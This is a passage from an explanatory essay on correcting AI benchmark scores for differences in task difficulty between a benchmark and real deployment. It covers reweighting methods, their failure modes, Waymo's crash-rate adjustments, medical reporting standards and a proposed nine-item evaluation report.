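| MNIST, simpler network | 70.9% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simpler network, hard images balanced by class | 65.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |

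With the simplest hard benchmark, all six estimates were within 0.8 points of the measured accuracy, even where the uncorrected score was 18 points too low.

The method starts to fail in the last row, where its estimate was 3.8 points too high. For that benchmark, the researchers chose equal numbers of hard images from each class of clothing. Hard images are not spread evenly across the classes, so this changed the kinds of hard images in the benchmark as well as their number. The method requires the benchmark's items within each difficulty level to be like a random draw from the original items at that level. Then the benchmark differs from the original only in its difficulty mix, and the evaluator can convert results in either direction.

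Mehrbakhsh and colleagues warn that hard benchmarks often don't meet this condition, because benchmark designers construct difficult items or select them specially. MMLU-Pro, for example, combines questions from MMLU with questions from other sources, so its hard questions are not a sample of MMLU's hard questions. The condition is even harder for a company to meet, because its hard tasks come from its own customers or staff, not from the collection that supplied the benchmark. The experiment shows that the arithmetic works when the items match, but it can't show how often a public benchmark's items match anyone's work.

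### Matching more than difficulty

Sorting items by several features besides difficulty makes them more comparable but soon leaves too few in each group. Predicting success on each real task separately can avoid this problem. A company could rate a sample of its tasks using the demand ratings of Zhou and colleagues, use a program trained on benchmark results to predict the chance of success on each, and average the predictions. Zhou and colleagues expect such predictions to become as good on new benchmarks as on familiar ones if the training items cover the possible combinations of demands well, but they have not tested this.

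*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) also reweights the benchmark but chooses the weights differently. Its method, EPA, needs graded cases from the benchmark and ungraded cases from the deployment. It weights the benchmark cases to match the deployment on a list of summary figures, such as the share of hard tasks and the share of long ones. Many sets of weights would do this, and EPA picks the set closest to equal, which keeps a few cases from dominating the result.

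If EPA has to match only the share of hard tasks, it gives each hard item in the example six times the weight of an easy one, as ordinary reweighting does. Its advantage over ordinary reweighting comes when there are several features. With three scales of five levels each, EPA would have to match the shares of only 15 levels instead of 125 combinations of levels.

Matching only the average difficulty can leave a score uncorrected even when the mix of tasks differs. For example, a benchmark of medium items has the same average difficulty as a deployment in which half the tasks are very easy and half very hard. Amoukou and colleagues therefore divide each feature into ten bins and match the share of cases in every bin. They do the same for the model's predictions.

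The researchers tested EPA on programs that make predictions from tables of data, including one that uses US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Moving to different states and years sometimes raised that program's average error by 24 to 34 points. In those cases, EPA's estimate of the new error was off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 16 to 19 points for three other methods, but 5.5 points is still too much for some decisions. EPA also depends on features with a clear meaning, such as age or income. The researchers leave images and deep neural networks to future work, and anyone using EPA for open-ended language tasks would have to rate the tasks first.

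### How a correction can go wrong

Reweighting can't provide an accuracy for a difficulty level at which the benchmark has no items. Suppose 40% of the company's tasks are easy, 50% are hard and 10% are harder than anything in the benchmark. The easy and hard tasks contribute 38% + 27.5% = 65.5% to the success rate. The hardest tasks could add up to 10 points. If the model does no better on them than on the hard tasks, they add at most 5.5 points, so the estimated success rate is between 65.5% and 71%. Narrow gaps in the benchmark's coverage do less harm, because we can roughly estimate the accuracy there from the items on either side.

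EPA has the same limit. If every benchmark item is easier than the average real task, no set of weights can make the two averages match, so EPA can only bring them as close as possible. A model may also do poorly on items easier than those in the benchmark. When Mehrbakhsh and colleagues left the easiest images out of a training set, the networks generally became worse at recognising those images.

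Wrong difficulty labels weaken the correction even if they are fairly rare. *RankLLM* (2026) estimates difficulty from models' results and reports 90% agreement with human judgments. Suppose that one in ten items at each level gets the wrong label, both on the benchmark and among the company's tasks. The group labelled "hard" on the benchmark will then contain 90 hard items and 40 easy ones, and the model's accuracy on it will be 67% instead of 55%. The corrected score will be about 78%, so the correction removes only half of the 16-point error. Because easy items outnumber hard ones four to one, mislabelling even a small fraction of them dilutes the hard group substantially. An evaluator can estimate the error rate by having several people label the same items, and then allow for it, much as Engstrom and colleagues did for the ImageNet photographs.

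Even with perfect labels, reweighting fails if the accuracy curve shifts. In the previous section's example, reweighting gives 71%, but the true rate is 65% because the model does worse on the company's tasks at both levels. The company can't detect this from the benchmark results, so it has to grade some real tasks at each level. Amoukou and colleagues note more generally that if the test and the deployment are truly incompatible, neither EPA nor any other reweighting can be expected to give an accurate estimate.

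The target mix can also change after the company measures it. If the share of hard tasks rises from 60% to 75%, the expected success rate falls from 71% to 65%. This failure is the easiest to fix, because the company only has to rate a new sample of tasks and repeat the last step, without testing the model again.

### When nobody knows the mix

Before a product launches, there are no real tasks to sample, and afterwards the developer may not see them. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) cite the complaint that developers don't know how people use their models unless the companies that deploy the models monitor use and share what they learn.

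An evaluator can still calculate the success rate for a range of plausible mixes. In the running example,

**Success rate = 95% − 40 points × share of hard tasks**

If between 40% and 70% of tasks are hard, the success rate is between 79% and 67%. A buyer may find it more useful to calculate the share of hard tasks above which the model falls below a required success rate. For a requirement of 80%, that share is 37.5%. The buyer then only has to judge whether the real share is above or below 37.5%, which is much easier than estimating it exactly.

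The break-even point is uncertain too, because it comes from only 100 hard items. The lower end of the 95% interval stays above 80% only if hard tasks make up less than about 29% of the total. A cautious buyer would use 29% as the limit and look for more evidence if the share might be between 29% and 37.5%.

With more than two levels, the evaluator can describe the plausible mixes by a few extreme ones, such as "mostly routine", "many hard tasks" and "some very hard tasks". The success rate on any blend of these mixes lies between their lowest and highest success rates, so the evaluator only needs to check the extremes. The same holds for comparisons between models. Model B from the earlier example leads model A by 3.2 points if 40% of the tasks are hard and by 11.6 points if 70% are, so it leads at every share of hard tasks in between. Hait points out that to show one system is better under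 every plausible mix, an evaluator can test each extreme at the usual confidence level. The level doesn't need to be stricter, as it normally would for several tests, because the claim holds only if every test succeeds, which already makes a false claim unlikely.

Leaving the choice of mix open makes the interval around a score wider when an evaluator checks results as they come in and may stop at any time. Hait compares two ways of getting an interval that remains valid under such checking. The first draws tasks directly from a single target mix. The second keeps a separate interval for each difficulty level, so that anyone can later apply their own mix and add the intervals up. In a simplified case with five equally common levels, the second method's interval is at least 2.2 times as wide as the first's.

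The weights can also be inferred from evidence other than a sample of tasks. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) reweights benchmark items so that the resulting ranking of models agrees with an outside ranking, such as one based on people's preferences, and reports that this works surprisingly well for models that were not used to set the weights. This could help a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't estimate a success rate, because weights that reproduce a ranking need not resemble anyone's mix of tasks.

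### Testing on real tasks instead

Grading a random sample of real tasks avoids most of these problems. It needs no difficulty scale and captures every difference between the benchmark and the deployment, including a shift in the accuracy curve. About 190 graded tasks would give a standard error of 3.3 points, the same as the corrected score based on 500 benchmark items and 200 rated tasks. A company that can grade 200 of its own tasks should therefore usually do so. Reweighting makes more sense if grading a task costs far more than rating its difficulty, or if the company wants to compare many models that already have published results at each difficulty level.

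Grading is often the obstacle. Rao and colleagues draw on 87 papers and three workshops attended by staff from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Workshop participants named the lack of reliable correct answers as a barrier, and one of the papers notes that such answers are often late, costly or unavailable. Benchmark questions come with an answer key, but an expert may need an afternoon to work out the right reply to a customer's legal question. It can also take a long time to see how well a system performed, as when its advice proves wrong months later.

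AI judges can grade at much lower cost, but they make mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a large set of answers graded by an AI judge with a small set that has trusted labels. One version of the method groups the answers by the judge's confidence and spreads the labels across the groups, because the judge's error rate may differ between them.

Privacy can also prevent outside evaluators from seeing the tasks. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and the company may have promised business customers not to share their data. Removing names isn't always enough, because timestamps and details of what someone did can still identify them. The company could instead rate the difficulty of its own tasks and publish only the proportion at each level, which would be enough for outsiders to reweight a benchmark.

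A random sample may also contain few rare cases or none. If one task in a thousand is dangerous, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no dangerous tasks. Rating tasks for difficulty before choosing which to grade helps here too. Suppose 1% of tasks are critical. A random 500 would include about five, but a company that first rates 10,000 tasks will find about 100. It can grade those along with 400 ordinary tasks, then multiply each result by the task type's share in real use divided by its share in the sample. The weight is 0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05 for a critical task and 0.99 ÷ 0.80 = 1.24 for an ordinary one. The company gets an overall success rate and a separate estimate for critical tasks based on 100 cases instead of five.

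### A precedent from driving

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, already publishes comparisons that use reweighting. The company wants to know whether its cars crash less often than human drivers, but its cars don't drive in the same places as everyone else. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe how Waymo adjusts for this. They divide each county into squares of about 1.3 square kilometres, calculate the human crash rate in each from public records, and weight the squares by where Waymo's cars drive:

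**Adjusted human crash rate = the sum, over all squares, of (share of Waymo's miles × human crash rate)**

The squares correspond to difficulty levels, and Waymo's miles are the target mix. The result is the crash rate that human drivers would have if they drove where Waymo does. The adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 38% in San Francisco (from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles), 21% in Los Angeles and 14% in the Phoenix area. For serious injuries in Los Angeles, the adjusted rate was about the same as the original. For fatal crashes, the intervals were too wide to tell whether the adjustment changed the rate in any of the three places.

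The mix of areas where Waymo drove changed as the service grew. Its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so adjusting for location lowered the human crash rate used for comparison. As the cars moved into the busier north-east of the city, the adjustment began to raise that rate, so a correction factor from early 2023 would have changed it in the wrong direction a year later.

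Time of day also matters. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), only 1.5% of human miles are driven between midnight and 4 a.m., when crash rates are two to six times the average, and Waymo's fleet does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used 127 million Waymo miles to adjust for place, day and time. They found that human drivers with Waymo's mix of all three would have crash rates 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall human average. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than that adjusted rate. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly 69% to 75%.

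The researchers work for Waymo, and the adjustment mostly makes the company look better, so it matters that others can check it. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), the company publishes how its miles are distributed within each area so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. Waymo still adjusts its public results, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, only for place. It explains that the underlying traffic data are annual averages with no breakdown by time of day, and that a lack of data on when and how people drive often prevents further adjustments. Chen and colleagues add that large squares may blur the differences between streets and pull the adjusted rate back towards the original, which would weaken the adjustment in the same way as wrong difficulty labels.

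Discussing an earlier Waymo study, the outside commentary *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crashes per mile driven are a better measure than raw crash counts, but that the comparison with human drivers also depends on how the human benchmark was built and which roads and conditions it covers.

Waymo knows its target mix almost exactly because its cars record where they go, and the human crash rates are based on billions of miles of driving. Most AI evaluators lack both advantages. A company that reweights a benchmark typically has a few hundred items and a few hundred rated tasks. Rare cases are a problem even for Waymo, which considers fatal crashes still too infrequent for a direct comparison with human drivers.

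## What an AI evaluation should report about difficulty

Buyers can reweight a benchmark score such as 87% for their own tasks only if the evaluator has also published accuracy at each difficulty level and defined the levels. Studies of medical tests used to have a similar gap, because many reported sensitivity and specificity but described the patients only briefly. Since 2003, medicine has had a standard list of what such studies should contain.

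### What medical researchers describe

That list is STARD, which began with 25 items and has had 30 since a 2015 revision. Several items concern the mix of patients. Researchers state what the test is for, who was eligible for the study, and how they found these people, for example through symptoms or an earlier test result. They also state whether they enrolled every eligible patient in turn, a random sample, or whoever was easiest to recruit. In the results, they report how severe the disease was in the patients who had it and which conditions the other patients had.

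Dr B, the imaginary family doctor, could have learned from a STARD-compliant report that the uninfected people in the case-control study were orthopaedic patients.

STARD doesn't prescribe a severity scale. Researchers choose one that suits the disease, such as the stage of a tumour or the number of bacteria in the stomach.

QUADAS-2, from 2011, is a tool for reviewing studies of diagnostic accuracy. Reviewers judge each study's risk of bias in four areas: how the researchers selected patients, how they carried out the test, how they established who had the disease, and whether all patients went through the same steps at the right times. In the first three areas, reviewers also judge applicability, which is whether the study's patients, test and definition of disease match the review's question.

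A study can have a low risk of bias and still apply poorly to another setting. The Portuguese result for the *Helicobacter* test may be an excellent estimate for Portugal, but it is a poor one for Mozambique. Evaluators should judge AI scores on both bias and applicability too, because a score can be accurate for a deliberately difficult benchmark such as RadLE and still not apply to ordinary work.

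STARD-AI, a version of STARD for diagnostic AI systems, followed in 2025 after a process involving more than 240 people. It adds or modifies 18 items, which cover the data, the AI system, how researchers evaluated the system, and whether it treats groups of patients fairly. It doesn't cover AI systems with other uses, such as a chatbot that writes programs.

### Whether the checklist improved reporting

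*Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Korevaar et al., 2015) checked 112 studies from 12 leading journals, all published in 2012, against the original 25-item STARD checklist. The average study reported 15.3 items, up from 11.9 in 2000 and 13.6 in 2004.

Reporting improved slowly. Nine years after STARD appeared, the average study still left out about four in ten checklist items. The comparison has no control group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the checklist. Better reporting also doesn't guarantee that readers use the information. Only 14 of 92 Cochrane reviews discussed the spectrum of patients as a reason for differences in accuracy.

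Reporting standards will probably be harder to enforce in AI evaluation than in medicine. A medical journal can reject a paper that ignores the STARD reporting guidelines, but many AI scores appear on leaderboards and company blogs, where no editor can require authors to follow a standard.

### What current guidance for AI asks for

NIST published AI 800-2, its guidance on benchmark testing, as a draft on 30 January 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. The guidance still seems to be a draft, since international guidance from July cites the January version and a NIST news list from early December includes newer documents but no final AI 800-2.

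Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST's draft tells evaluators to specify how they intend to use the results and what capability they want to measure, quantify uncertainty, and avoid claims that go beyond a benchmark's scope. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft also recommends that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". This may be the most useful provision for a buyer whose mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's, because anyone with item-level results can sort the items by difficulty and calculate the accuracy at each level.

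In comments on the draft, the Princeton researchers wanted evaluators to report some measures separately by task difficulty. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a US fair-housing organisation and 17 others, asked for results by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics in high-stakes fields such as housing and lending. It also asked for field tests and monitoring after deployment.

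NIST's statistical guidance, AI 800-3, shows that evaluators can find differences hidden by an average even without difficulty labels. A set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two groups of questions, one about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. NIST found that the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table question, but their results varied more from one table question to another. The logic questions showed the reverse. Changing the mix of questions could therefore affect the average more for the table questions, because the failures there are more concentrated in particular questions.

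The international guidance is *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is for independent evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of government bodies from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Kenya. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the document as the Network's first best-practice guidance.

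In its advice on choosing a benchmark, the Network says evaluators should document the items' "intended difficulty" and consider whether the range of difficulty suits the intended use of the results. It explains that a benchmark that is too easy or too hard is no use for comparing models. But a benchmark can have a good range for comparing models and still have the wrong mix of difficulties for predicting success in use. The benchmark in the running example may rank models well even though it overstates success at the company by 16 points.

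A later passage comes closer to the idea of a target mix. It advises evaluators to reflect real conditions as far as practical and to use tasks whose complexity is close to that of real use. However, the guidance excludes the interpretation of results, and although it tells evaluators to keep full logs, it doesn't ask them to publish results by difficulty. An evaluator could follow all of it and still publish a score of 87% without saying how many items were hard.

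*Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls for a dataset representative of the task. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of tests for AI systems that do research, recommends that evaluators report the claim they intend to make, the sample, and the conditions under which the result applies. Both recommendations imply a target mix, because a sample can be representative only of a particular set of tasks.

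### What evaluators publish now

*BetterBench*, a 2024 study led by Anka Reuel at Stanford, compared 24 AI benchmarks with 46 good practices and found that their quality varied widely. Most did not report whether differences between models were statistically significant, and most did not make it easy for others to repeat the results.

*BetterBench* assessed the benchmarks themselves. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked at the scores that people publish from them. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff, and built a system that collects published results into a standard record. When they applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, they found large gaps:

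| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Share of the 28 documentation fields with an entry, for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |

The median benchmark thus has entries for the equivalent of about three fields out of 28. This is partly because the system takes descriptions of benchmarks from another project, which had records for only 211 of the 635. For the other two-thirds, fields that depend on those records are likely to be empty even if the benchmark's paper documented everything. The figure is therefore better evidence that the information is hard to find in one place than that it was never written down.

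The missing settings are a clearer problem. They include the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained an average of 16.6% of them.

When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues note that this threshold does not account for chance, which can easily produce such a gap on a benchmark of 30 items. Different settings can also produce one, and readers can rarely tell which caused a given gap.

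Evaluation Cards could record results by difficulty with little change. The system already attaches each score to a path from a benchmark family down to a part of one benchmark and a metric. Reuel and colleagues mention that the subjects within MATH, a mathematics benchmark, differ in difficulty. If a benchmark's easy and hard items were listed as separate parts, each part would have its own score.

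### What EU law requires

As the first section explained, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare an accuracy level without specifying which cases it should average over. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must describe how the system performs for particular groups of people.

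A harder mix of tasks looks like such a circumstance. A provider that knows its system does worse on hard tasks can foresee that the success rate will fall if customers give it more of them. But the Act doesn't mention difficulty, and nobody can be sure how regulators will read the provision until the duties apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. The EU's code of practice for these models is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. According to the Network, the chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that test results carry over to real conditions. A developer would struggle to show this without knowing something about how difficult real tasks are.

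### A proposed standard

An evaluation report with the following nine items would let readers judge whether a score applies to their own tasks and correct it if it doesn't. Some items come from existing guidance. The parts marked as proposals go beyond it, often by applying a medical rule to test items.

| Item | What the evaluator reports | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use and target mix | The decision that the score should inform, the share of real tasks at each difficulty level, and the evidence for it | Intended use: STARD, and NIST's draft according to Smith. Target mix: proposal |
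| 2. Origin of the items | Where they came from, what the authors removed, and why | Proposal, based on STARD's items on eligibility and recruitment |
| 3. Difficulty scale | What each level means, who or what assigned the labels, and how often raters agreed | Intended difficulty: the Network. The rest: proposal |
| 4. Difficulty mix | The number of benchmark items at each level | Proposal, based on STARD's item on severity |
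| 5. Accuracy at each level | A success rate and a margin of error for each | Margins of error: the Network. Separate levels: proposal |
| 6. Item-level results | The difficulty level and the result of every attempt, for each item | Results: NIST's draft, according to Princeton University. Levels: proposal |
| 7. Reweighted score | The expected success rate at the target mix, or a range if the mix is uncertain | Proposal; Waymo does this for crash rates |
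| 8. Levels with too few items | Any level at which the margin of error exceeds 10 points, or for which there are no items | Proposal |
| 9. Limits | Kinds of task and conditions of use to which the score does not apply | *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* |

The 10-point threshold in item 8 is a matter of judgment. Meeting it takes about 100 items at a level where the system succeeds half the time, and fewer where it nearly always succeeds or fails. If an evaluator divides 100 hard items evenly among five groups of users, each group has 20 items and a margin of error of about 22 points, which is too wide to be informative. Evaluators would therefore need much larger benchmarks to report the breakdowns that NFHA wants at each level of difficulty.

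Item 6 could conflict with keeping a benchmark secret, which the Network recommends to stop models from training on the questions. The evaluator can avoid this conflict by publishing each question's number, difficulty level and result, but not the question itself.

Item 9 matters most when a developer bases a claim on a score. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Item 9 would require a developer to also state which users and requests those tests represent.

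### The running example as a report

To fill in the form for the running example, we need to invent some details. Suppose a software company wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its programs without help, and the benchmark consists of bugs from public software projects.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Intended use and target mix | Repairing faults at this company without human help. 60% of tasks are hard, based on 200 tasks chosen at random (margin: 7 points) |
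| 2. Origin of the items | 560 reported faults from public projects. The authors removed 60 because the reports were unclear |
| 3. Difficulty scale | Easy: under an hour for a skilled engineer. Hard: an hour or more. Two engineers rated items and company tasks together, before the agent attempted them, and agreed on 97% |
| 4. Difficulty mix | 400 easy items and 100 hard ones |
| 5. Accuracy at each level | Easy: 95% (93% to 97%). Hard: 55% (45% to 65%) |
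| 6. Item-level results | A public file with 500 rows |
| 7. Reweighted score | 71% at the company's mix (margin: 6.5 points), compared with 87% at the benchmark's own mix |
| 8. Levels with too few items | No items that take an engineer more than a day, and none among the 200 company tasks |
| 9. Limits | Unclear fault reports; tasks of more than a day; use in which an engineer checks the work and asks again |

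The margin of 6.5 points in item 7 allows for uncertainty about both the agent's accuracy and the company's mix of tasks. For item 8, a random sample of 200 tasks contained none longer than a day, but such tasks could still plausibly make up about 1.5% of the company's total.

Item 2 can change the conclusion. The benchmark leaves out unclear fault reports, but the company's engineers write some every week. Suppose 20 of the 200 sampled tasks have unclear reports and the other 180 have the same difficulty mix as before. The benchmark then supports the 71% figure only for those 180. If the agent fails on every unclear task, its overall success rate is 64%, and if it succeeds on all of them, it is 74%. A reader who didn't know about the 60 missing faults would have no reason to consider this.

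The 71% is also a forecast. If the company later grades a sample of its own tasks and measures 65%, as in the earlier example, the report should include that figure and give it more weight than the forecast.

### Objections

The most obvious objection to labelling difficulty is the time it takes, but most of the work only has to be done once. If each rating takes two minutes and two engineers both rate 500 benchmark items and 200 company tasks, they need about 47 working hours in total. Later evaluators can reuse the benchmark labels, so a company then needs only about 13 hours to rate its own sample. A language model could also do much of the rating, as GPT-4o did for Zhou and colleagues, with people checking a sample of its ratings.

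Evaluators would have to do the work of reporting the nine items, often without benefiting from it. Reuel and colleagues observe that poor reporting harms those who rely on the results rather than those who produce them, and that earlier checklists saw little use because they were a burden to fill in. They therefore take information from existing records where possible and accept incomplete ones. The same approach would suit the nine items. An evaluator who can report only one should publish the file of item-level results with difficulty labels, since readers can work out items 4, 5 and 8 from it. The full list would still be a burden for small evaluators, and the Network leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should put first.

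There is no agreed difficulty scale, but an AI evaluator can name the scale used, as researchers do under STARD. The evaluator can also use a second scale to check how much the choice matters. Suppose the second scale, based on experts' ratings of what each task demands, puts 150 of the 500 items at the hard level. The agent gets 96% of the easy items and 66% of the hard ones right, so its benchmark score is still 87%. If this scale classes 70% of the company's tasks as hard, the corrected score is 75%, compared with 71% on the first scale. The corrected scores differ by 4 points, but 87% is much too high on either scale.

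Naming a difficulty scale doesn't by itself make reports comparable. If one evaluator defines "hard" by human time and another by the failure rate of last year's models, nobody can combine or compare their results by level unless both publish item-level data and someone relabels the items on one scale. This part of the objection will hold until evaluators share a scale, and no existing scale has enough support to become the standard.

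Companies may also object that their usage data is confidential. This is hardly an obstacle for a buyer, which can rate its own tasks and correct the score in private. A company that wants to publish its target mix can release only the share of tasks at each difficulty level, as the previous section explained.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem when a developer makes a public claim about success in use but withholds the evidence for the mix of task difficulty. In the running example, understating the share of hard tasks by 20 percentage points would raise the corrected score by 8 points. Outsiders could not detect this from the shares alone. An independent auditor with access to a sample of the logs could, but without such an audit readers have to trust the developer.

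The developer of a general-purpose model might have no target mix of easy and hard tasks, because millions of people use the model for different things. That is a good reason not to publish a single expected success rate, but the developer should still report accuracy at each difficulty level so that users can calculate their own. It can also give results for several named mixes. The example model would succeed on 87% of tasks if 20% were hard, 79% if 40% were, and 63% if 80% were. OpenAI already does something similar in its system cards, which report results for difficult prompts and ordinary traffic separately.

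A single accuracy curve for a general-purpose model averages over very different kinds of work, so a lawyer and an architect may need different curves. Testing ten kinds of work at two levels of difficulty, with 100 items for each combination, would take 2,000 items. A large developer could do that, but it would still leave out many uses, so separate curves would only partly solve the problem.

The most serious objection is that reweighting gives developers a new way to make their models look better. The developer of the example model could report any figure from 55% to 95% by choosing the mix, without falsifying any results. Two competing developers could also each truthfully claim to be ahead by choosing the mix that favors their own model, as the developers of models A and B could in the earlier comparison.

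Items 1, 5 and 7 limit this by requiring the developer to give evidence for the mix, publish the accuracy at each difficulty level and show the score at the benchmark's own mix beside the reweighted one. A competitor or journalist can then recalculate the score with a different mix. Developers could also publicly register the target mix and the difficulty scale before running the test. The Network describes such preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations, but the field for a preregistration link was empty for every benchmark in the records that Reuel and colleagues collected.

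Even with a registered mix, a developer can try several benchmarks in private and register a plan only for the one on which its model does well. Independent tests are the best protection against this, but 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the same records have results from only one party.
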